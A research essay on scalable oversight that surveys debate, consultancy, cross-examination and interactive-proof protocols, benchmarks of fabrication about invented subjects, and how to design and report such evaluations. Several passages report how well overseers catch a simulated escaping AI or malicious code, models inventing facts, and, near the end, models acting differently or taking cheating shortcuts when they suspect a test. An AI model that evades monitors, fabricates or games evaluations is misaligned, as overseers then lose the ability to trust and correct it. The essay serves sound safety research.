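Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model that is more capable than its judge, whether the judge is a person or a weaker model. Most proposed solutions have strong models help the judge. These models can supply skill, such as the ability to find a bug in a program, or facts, such as where a chemist was born. When a subject is poorly documented, the judge mainly lacks facts.

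The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in 2018:

1. Two copies of a strong model get the same question and defend different answers.
2. Each writes an argument, then reads the other's argument and replies, usually for a few rounds.
3. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
4. If developers use the debate for training, the debater whose answer the judge chose earns the reward.

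The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so honest debaters will tend to win.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding. In many experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

### Quoting from a text the judge can't see

Some debate experiments deliberately withhold the reference record from the judge. The debaters read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. Because the researchers have the story and the answer key, they can count every error the judge misses.

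*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with judges who could not read the story they were asked about. Debaters could quote the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations matched the text. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, language models were right 48% of the time and people 60%. With a debate, those figures rose to 76% and 88%.

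Quotations give the judge part of the missing record. Suppose a biography says that a chemist was born in York and grew up in Leeds. A consultant arguing that she was born in Leeds can quote only the line about her childhood. In a debate, the opponent will quote the line about York, which settles the question. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites an earlier study in which many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

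If this explanation is right, debate should help less when the judge can read the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy does weaken in that case. They infer that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

Quotation is much less useful to an opponent when a debater invents a medal for the chemist, since a biography is unlikely to contradict the claim. The opponent can only point out that the debater hasn't supported it with a quotation. That reply is strong if the biography lists all her medals, but weak if the biography is two paragraphs long and might omit a real one. The story experiments avoid this problem because the debaters have the whole text and the questions are about what it contains.

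### Weak baselines

Beating consultancy is a low bar for debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that such a result may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Comparing a judge who hears a debate with one who gets no help is also unfair, since the second judge has seen less information.

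Letting the consultant choose its own answer, which researchers call open consultancy, creates a different problem. Suppose a judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones and is equally likely to agree with the consultant whether it is right or wrong:

| Answer the consultant defends | How often the judge agrees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong one half the time | 80% | 50% |
| Its own, which is right 90% of the time | 80% | 74% |
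| Its own, which is right 90% of the time | 100% | 90% |

The most accurate judge is the one that accepts everything, and it misses every error the consultant makes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much better a model does by defending the truth:

score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has defended it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has defended that one. If both are 0.8, the difference between their natural logs is zero and the model gains nothing from honesty. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

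In a small test on 100 school maths problems, debate scored best by this measure, and consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help. Some of the stronger models had a calculator and the judge didn't, so the test mostly measured how well the methods help a judge who lacks skill. The measure requires an answer key, and it assumes that a model told to defend a falsehood argues as a dishonest model would.

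### Judges who lack skill instead of information

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to maths, coding and logic, where the judge was weaker than the debaters but could see the whole problem. Debate was little better than having the judge answer directly. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

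Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps such judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

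| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

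Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and if the judge checks the critic's objections. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge rarely checked what the critic said. Among the judge's correct verdicts, the share in which it had checked the solution itself was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. When a critic was present, the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said.

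This account is plausible, but it rests on five pairs of models. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the judges' labels and didn't train a model on those labels, so the benefit for training is still a guess.

Both conditions are harder to meet for obscure facts. A critic can expose a bug by giving an input on which the program fails, and the judge can check this by working through that input. If a critic says the chemist was born in York, the judge has no similar way to check the claim. If her birthplace is also missing from the critic's training data, the critic is unlikely to do better than the judge.

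*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding information is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability. That is a fair objection to using experiments that hide a story from the judge to predict how people will supervise superhuman models. The objection matters less here because a judge without a reference record really is missing information.

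An alternative to standard debate has two models look for the point that causes their disagreement and lets either one change its mind. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method assumes that the models are honest, and the analysis covers only questions where they start out disagreeing and at least one is right. On an obscure subject, both may be wrong, and if they agree on an invented answer, the judge will probably accept it.

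### How people and weaker models respond to debate

Carro and colleagues tested judges who lacked facts, but gave the debaters no text to quote. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about each pair. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate or consultancy:

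| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved by a statistically significant amount, but debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started ten points lower, and the scores of people who are guessing tend to drift back towards 50% even if they learn nothing. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 members, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores.

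Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The AI judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, so debate could add little to what they knew and could make their answers worse. This explanation fits the story experiments, where the judge couldn't have known the answer.

The people in this study also gained much less than those in Khan and colleagues' study, who went from 60% to 88%. One likely reason is that the debaters had no text to quote. Without verified quotations, a judge who doesn't know the subject can only compare two fluent arguments. The studies also differed in their questions, their debaters and the judges' starting beliefs, so this comparison can't prove that quotations made the difference.

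Using several judges may help when the judges are people. When the researchers combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate. Larger panels of AI judges didn't reliably do better than small ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with beliefs assigned by the researchers, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was wrong and outnumbered. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so discussion among them can spread an error as easily as correct it.

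### Judges who already know the model's answer

Outside debate experiments, a judge usually knows which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this knowledge affects people. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from GPT-3.5. The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group deferred to the model less and was more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

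The second study let people use the web as a reference record. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its argument for that answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it.

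Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Partial documentation could make this worse. If a biography of the chemist confirms her profession and university but doesn't mention a medal, a reader may still trust the model's claim about her medal.

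Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. A person who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75% but caught none of its errors, so independent judgments may be more useful than their average score suggests. Ten people are too few to show that judges should work without AI help.

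Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method of helping human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern leading model. Elasky and colleagues beat it in three of their five pairs, but their judges were AIs and could see the problems in full.

### As the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight deteriorates as the overseen model becomes stronger than the overseer. They had models of different abilities play four games that each set an overseer against a model trying to defeat it. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, measured by Elo, a rating system from chess. With a 400-point gap, the stronger player should win about 10 times out of 11. The estimated success rates at that gap in general ability were:

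| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in a game of Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin would succeed 50% of the time in debate, so debate isn't necessarily the safest of these. The estimates also assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. They come from the fitted lines, not from experiments in which models oversaw each other in a chain.

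More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the trend wouldn't carry over to facts missing from every model's training data.

### When there is no record to quote

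If neither the judge nor the debaters have a record, the judge can still cross-examine the model and look for contradictions. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer in the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or both.

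Cross-examination works best on a model that makes a new guess each time it is asked. It is less useful when a model keeps repeating the same wrong name, as the small models that Huang and colleagues tested often did. Recchia and colleagues expect simple searches for contradictions to fail against a skilled deceiver, because it could keep its story consistent.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that cross-examination also depends on what the questioner knows. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers, then accepted or rejected them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9% of right first answers unchanged and 14.9% of wrong ones. On the harder *Humanity's Last Exam*, it accepted 25.0% of right ones and 32.1% of wrong ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right. A stronger pair did much better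 on the same *Humanity's Last Exam* questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 73.5% of right first answers and 36.9% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims.

Their main proposal is more formal. It draws on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier through a series of small checks. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts:

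1. Before the dialogue, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet.
2. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.
3. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the organiser multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/r.
5. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if time runs out first.

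Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, and r is the highest probability that a false claim passes one check:

r = 1 − c(1 − q)

where c is the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly, and q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the organiser makes no mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ, however cleverly the model answers.

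The number of checks depends heavily on how many faults there are. If only one of 100 requirements fails, q is 0.99. With c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time.

Random checks are better at finding widespread fabrication. Suppose a model's biography of the chemist makes 100 claims, and the judge wants to rule out biographies in which at least ten are invented, so q is 0.9. If the judge carries out 99% of checks correctly, 29 passed checks are enough. But an entirely true biography also has to pass all 29, and the proof guarantees only about a 75% chance of that (0.99²⁹), even if the model always supplies the right evidence.

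Small checks can also make up for a lack of skill. In another example, a person has to confirm the product of two tables of numbers. With assumed error rates, multiplying the tables directly could miss up to 6.2% of wrong results, while five quick random checks would miss at most 3.3%. The person has all the numbers, so the record in this example is complete. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the protocol on people, and they say its guarantees don't extend to tasks whose evidence is unavailable.

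To see why, suppose the judge's records cover only 60 of the biography's 100 claims, and all ten inventions are among the other 40. If the judge passes claims that have no record, no number of checks will expose the inventions. If the judge fails such claims, even an entirely true biography has less than one chance in two million of passing 29 checks (0.6²⁹). The judge could sample only from the 60 documented claims, but inventions that result from ignorance are probably more common among the other 40.

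## How to design evaluations for poorly documented subjects

An overseer can't choose what users ask about, but a researcher testing it can choose questions that somebody can answer. The researcher can ask about a subject that doesn't exist, since any detailed answer about it is false. For a real subject, the researcher can hide a known answer from the overseer or ask the question before the answer comes out. Failing that, the researcher can pay experts to find the answers to a sample of questions.

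### Subjects that don't exist

*PhantomBench* is a collection of 62,411 names for things that don't exist. Its creators, Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen, made the names from parts of real ones:

1. For technical terms, a program joins pieces of two real words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with blends like this or with words from other terms. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".
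2. For events, places and creative works, it joins a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human".
3. It searches for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discards any name that appears even once. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates.
4. It limits how often the same pattern recurs, which reduced the rest to 62,411.

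The researchers asked 23 models about these names, using the full set for six small models and subsets for the others. Some questions asked whether the thing existed. Others asked what it meant, or when or where it originated. A judge model then decided whether each response abstained, and every response that didn't counted as a hallucination. These are the hallucination rates for four of the models on invented terms:

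| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.6 Flash seldom said that invented terms were real, but it explained about two in five of them when the question assumed they existed. Jung and Gonen conclude that models fabricate more when a question presumes that its subject exists. This probably explains part of the result, but questions about when and where a term originated presume the same thing, and Llama did better on those than on the direct question. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning also allows a wider range of plausible answers.

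Readers can also guess what some of the invented terms would mean. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" could work out a likely meaning. The judge's instructions allowed guesses only if the model showed enough uncertainty, so some of the 41.6% may be sensible guesses that the model stated too confidently. Such guesses are much weaker evidence of fabrication than an invented date.

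A model that says "no" whenever a term looks odd would do well on the direct question without representing anything definite about the term. The jump from 6% to 42% therefore doesn't show that the model knows the terms aren't real and explains them anyway, although it looks a little like that kind of deception.

Bigger and more specialised models weren't reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. A legal model had a hallucination rate of 89.7% on invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general model it was built on, but a medical version of Gemma did much better than the original.

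The measured rates also miss some fabrication. When the researchers read 64 abstentions by hand, they found false or invented claims in 11. Mistral 7B, for example, answered a question about the "Delta Air train crash" by saying that the crash wasn't widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

### From invented subjects to rare ones

Invented names are useful mainly if models treat them like rare but real subjects. To test this, Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare real ones that appear at most 15 times in Dolma and common ones that appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with rates on rare concepts and 0.31 with rates on common ones. Models also declined to answer in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by expressing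 uncertainty or suggesting a different term.

There is good evidence that questions about invented subjects can predict when a model will attempt an answer about a rare real one. They don't measure how often that answer will be right, because no answer about an invented subject is right. The models with the lowest hallucination rates also tended to decline more questions about common concepts, so a fair test should mix invented names with rare real ones and count refusals on the real ones separately.

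A name that doesn't appear in Dolma may still be real. Jung and Gonen had a model with web search check 2,260 of the names, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Excluding those changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.2 points. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Of the discarded names, 3,402 appeared once in Dolma and 1,895 appeared twice. The formula therefore gives about 3,050 real names that Dolma missed, or 3.9% of the names that passed the search. Web pages often contain copied text, which reduces the number of names that appear only once, so the true figure could be higher.

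Publishing a list of invented names online is a bigger threat, because later models can learn from their training data that the names are fake. Jung and Gonen plan to release their program so that researchers can generate new names, which solves this problem as long as the researchers keep the new lists private.

Invented subjects may be too easy a test for models that can search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often declined to explain invented names, probably because the search found nothing. A search for a rare real subject usually finds a few pages, and the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested did far worse with nearly relevant evidence than with none.

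*PhantomBench* measures only the model's error rate, because the judge is told that the term doesn't exist. A researcher could measure the overseer's miss rate by giving the same answers to an overseer without that information and counting how many descriptions of invented subjects it accepts. Neither the model nor the overseer has any record of these subjects, as with the soil chemistry paper with two citations. The researcher would also need to include correct answers about real obscure subjects, since otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer.

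### Hiding the answers from the overseer

Real subjects have right answers, so a test can also measure how often an overseer rejects the truth. Researchers hid answers in this way in the internet standards experiment and the debates about hidden stories, but they changed only the reference record. To separate the effects of the two gaps, a researcher has to vary the training record as well:

1. Choose facts with reliable answers, half of them well covered in the model's training data and half barely covered.
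2. In each half, delete a random half of the answers from the overseer's record.
3. Have the model answer every question and the overseer grade the answers, then mark both against the complete record.
4. For each of the four groups, calculate the model's error rate, the share of errors that the overseer passed, and the share of correct answers that it rejected.

The first step is the hardest, because few developers publish their training data. The training data for the RedPajama models is public, and Zhang and colleagues, in their work on word counts, built an index for looking up any phrase in it. But rare subjects also differ from common ones in other ways that could cause errors.

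Researchers can use invented facts to test how the amount of documentation affects error rates. Miao and Kearns trained models on made-up biographies, and a researcher could do the same while randomly choosing which people appear once and which appear a hundred times. Any difference in the error rate would then come from how often each person appeared in the training data. However, facts a small model learns from a short period of extra training may not behave like facts a large model learned in pretraining.

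Suppose the experiment produced these invented results, where each cell shows the error rate, the miss rate, and their product:

| | Complete reference record | Answers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data covers the subject well** | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 5% × 20% = 1% |
| **Training data barely covers it** | 40% × 10% = 4% | 40% × 80% = 32% |

Deleting answers would add half a point of undetected error on familiar subjects and 28 points on unfamiliar ones. We should expect some difference of this kind if the overseer is a language model. The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that such an overseer can fill in a missing answer about a famous person from its training. An experiment that varied only one record would miss this difference.

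If undetected errors were about as common in the bottom right cell as in the others, that would be strong evidence against the claim that oversight fails first on poorly documented subjects. This could happen if the model declined most of the questions in that cell.

### Testing whether missing records change the model

The experiment so far tests the overseer. It can't show whether gaps in the reference record make a model more deceptive or sycophantic, because the model answers before the overseer checks and doesn't know which answers are missing from the record. To test that, the researcher has to train one copy of the model with an overseer that has the complete record, and another copy with an overseer whose record has gaps.

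The gaps must also follow a pattern the model can learn. If the researcher deletes reference answers at random, the model can't predict which of its claims will go unchecked, so whatever it learns will affect all its answers. Real gaps are concentrated in certain subjects, such as obscure people or less widely spoken languages. To imitate this, the researcher could delete every reference answer about chemists for one copy of the model and every one about botanists for another, then see where each copy's behaviour gets worse.

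The most informative questions are those that the original model answered correctly every time. Several results are possible:

| Result after training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| False answers depend only on how well the training data covers the subject | Ignorance is a sufficient explanation |
| The model now gives false answers in the unchecked category to questions it used to get right | Missing records encourage deception, if the model still represents the right answer |
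| The model gives in to a user's wrong opinion more often in the unchecked category | Missing records encourage sycophancy |
| The model gets worse in both categories equally | A weaker overseer does harm, but the harm doesn't concentrate in the gaps |

The second result needs a follow-up because training may have damaged the model's knowledge. The researcher could ask it the same questions in multiple-choice form, or read its internal states with a classifier built before training, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with logic puzzles.

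A researcher needs about 430 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false answers from 5% to 10%. The number of training runs is a bigger problem than the number of questions, because two copies of a model can turn out differently by chance. One run of each kind wouldn't prove much, however many questions the models answered.

Even with many runs, this design covers only facts that somebody has recorded. It tests what happens when an overseer lacks an existing record. Oversight may be worse for subjects that have no record at all, in ways this design can't detect.

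### Answers that arrive later

Sometimes a researcher can get the correct answer by waiting. Suppose a company will publish its first-quarter sales in May. In April, when neither the model nor the overseer can look up the figure, the researcher asks the model for it, has the overseer grade the reply, and saves the reply and the grade. Once the company publishes the figure, the researcher can check whether the model was right and whether the overseer graded the reply correctly. This measures both factors in the rate of undetected error on a real question, without withholding information from the model or the overseer.

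The best questions are about things that have already happened. A model may readily admit that it can't know next year's sales, because everyone knows that the future is uncertain, and still invent a figure for last quarter. A forecasting test could therefore make the model look more honest than it is about obscure facts. Forecasts are better for testing whether a model's confidence is justified. A common measure is the Brier score:

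score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the probability that the model gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, a model that always gives them 80% scores 0.16 on average. A model that always gives them 99% scores about 0.20, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

An easier version of the design uses questions about things too recent to be in a model's training data, like the questions in *Skills That Don't Exist*. These questions soon stop working because newer models' training data covers their subjects. A researcher who reuses them a year later may mistake the effect of newer training data for greater honesty.

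Waiting also favors facts that eventually get published. Organizations release accounts and minutes on a schedule, but nobody will announce where an obscure chemist was born.

### Answers that stay private

Private archives, such as a laboratory's old notebooks or an unscanned parish register, can supply real answers that are missing from both the training data and the overseer's record. They are therefore the closest match to the cases of most concern, in which both records are thin but a true answer exists.

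When a researcher sends a company's model questions based on private records, the company may keep the questions, and the answers may leak into later training data if anyone publishes them. It is safer to use each question for only one round of testing. Private records also contain mistakes that no second source would reveal. Outsiders can't check the answer key, but the researcher can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the test and the key itself afterwards. This at least proves that nobody changed the answers in between.

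AI companies have large private archives of people's conversations with their models. OpenAI used its archive to check whether public conversations are a good basis for safety tests. Researchers took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each. A judge model graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the results with their best estimates of how often the same misbehaviour occurred in recent private use.

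Researchers tend to write questions about subjects they can easily look up, and real conversations can help correct this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers describe keeping the start of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and replaying them with an unreleased model. A researcher could draw obscure questions from conversations like these but would need to look for the answers elsewhere, because the private data in that study supplied only rates of misbehaviour. Those rates may also miss factual errors. If a model invents a medal for a chemist and the grader can't tell, the error may be missing from both the predicted and the observed rates.

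### Dividing expert labels between subjects

If nobody has the answers ready, experts may be able to find them by visiting an archive or writing to the people involved. This is expensive, so the researcher has to choose which answers the experts should check.

The first step is to sort questions into bands by coverage. For the reference record, researchers can check whether the overseer's sources contain the answer. For the training record, they usually estimate coverage from citation counts for papers, page views for people and places, and phrase counts in a public collection of text for almost anything.

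Suppose 80% of users' questions are about well documented subjects, where the model is wrong 5% of the time, and 20% are about poorly documented ones, where it is wrong 40% of the time. The overall error rate is 12%. With 500 expert labels, the obvious plan is to check 400 answers from the first group and 100 from the second. But answers in the second group vary more, so each label there is more informative. The rule that statisticians normally use, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, is to make the number of labels in each group proportional to

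W × √(p(1 − p))

where W is the group's share of all questions and p is its error rate.

- For well documented subjects, this is 0.8 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.174.
- For poorly documented subjects, it is 0.2 × √(0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.098.

The poorly documented group should therefore get 0.098/(0.174 + 0.098), or 36% of the labels, which is 180. This lowers the standard error of the overall error rate from 1.31 to 1.22 percentage points, a level that would otherwise require about 580 labels in total. The standard error for the poorly documented group falls more, from 4.9 points to 3.7.

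This division is best only for estimating the overall error rate, and a researcher interested in the gap between the groups should go further:

| What the researcher wants to estimate | Labels for well documented subjects | Labels for poorly documented subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate, without the rule | 400 | 100 |
| Overall error rate, with the rule | 320 | 180 |
| Difference between the two error rates | 154 | 346 |
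| Overall rate of undetected error | 193 | 307 |

The last row uses the invented miss rates given at the start, 10% and 80%, and assumes experts check only answers the overseer has passed. Most of the uncertainty is then in the second group, where far more of the passed answers are wrong.

The rule requires error rates that the researcher doesn't know in advance, but a rough guess is enough. A researcher who guessed 20% when the true error rate on poorly documented subjects was 40% would give those subjects 157 labels instead of 180, and the variance of the overall estimate would be only 1% above the minimum. A pilot with 50 labels in each group would usually be accurate enough. Verdicts from a judge model can make the estimate more precise for the same number of labels, within the limits that Dorner and colleagues proved.

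Zhong and colleagues needed to see how errors changed across the full range of citation counts, so they aimed for equal numbers of papers in each citation band. Papers with at most two citations make up about 9% of such a sample, but 36.9% of the papers it was drawn from. An unweighted average would therefore overstate how well the models do on a typical paper. To estimate an overall rate, researchers have to weight each band's result by its real share of papers. The estimate would still describe a typical paper, though users may ask mostly about famous ones.

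### How imperfect proxies shrink the gap

Every way of measuring training coverage produces errors. When Zhong and colleagues searched Google for a paper by H. White called "Is this tragic or comic", they got 49.3 million hits. The paper had no citations, but the words in its title are common. Counts in training data can also underestimate coverage. Zhang and colleagues found that 44.4% of the five-token sequences in one set of ordinary questions didn't appear in 1.3 trillion tokens of text. Even an unremarkable phrase like "asked king to send him" was missing, so a count of zero for one wording doesn't mean the model never learned about the subject.

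Mistakes like these usually make the gap in error rates between bands look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 5% and 40%, but a fifth of the questions in each band belong in the other. The measured rates will be 12% and 33%, so the gap will shrink from 35 points to 21. A researcher who finds no gap should check the proxy before concluding that coverage doesn't matter. The simplest check is to sort the same questions by a second proxy and see whether the result changes.

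### What to report

A single accuracy figure hides most of what these designs can measure. The results should be separate for each band, and should keep wrong answers, refusals and unverifiable claims apart. An invented example with one claim per answer might look like this:

| | Well documented | Poorly documented | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Wrong | 4% | 20% | 7.2% |
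| Declined | 4% | 35% | 10.2% |
| Experts couldn't settle it | 2% | 15% | 4.6% |

Of the questions the model answered about poorly documented subjects, it got at least 31% wrong (20/65), and 54% (35/65) if all the unsettled answers are also wrong. Someone who reads only the last column would put its error rate at about 7%.

An evaluation has to report refusals alongside errors. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as an observable decision and does not call a lower answer rate a failure without also reporting the risk of error. Whether a 35% refusal rate is too high depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a test can make that explicit by penalising wrong answers.

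Evaluations are most likely to omit unsettled answers, because experts tend to leave out cases they can't resolve. Most of these cases will be in the least documented band, so omitting them would repeat the problem doctors call verification bias.

For each band, the evaluation also needs to report the share of wrong answers that the overseer passed and the share of correct answers that it rejected.

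### Models that suspect a test

All of these designs rely on a model behaving in a test as it does in ordinary use, which is becoming a weaker assumption. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are eroding, some faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

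A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, where a judge using readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that the card gives little information about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

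Experiments that tell a model it is in a test give mixed results:

- The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.
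- *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values skew their answers, found that a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all models.
- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in an evaluation. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed their success rates a lot, and in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

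A model that already assumes it is being tested learns nothing from an announcement that it is. This could explain the third result but not the first two, where the announcement clearly mattered. The tasks and models also differed, so it is hard to conclude more.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of the models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. So researchers can't assume that a model will always behave better when it suspects a test, or that models will behave at least as badly in real use as they do in tests.

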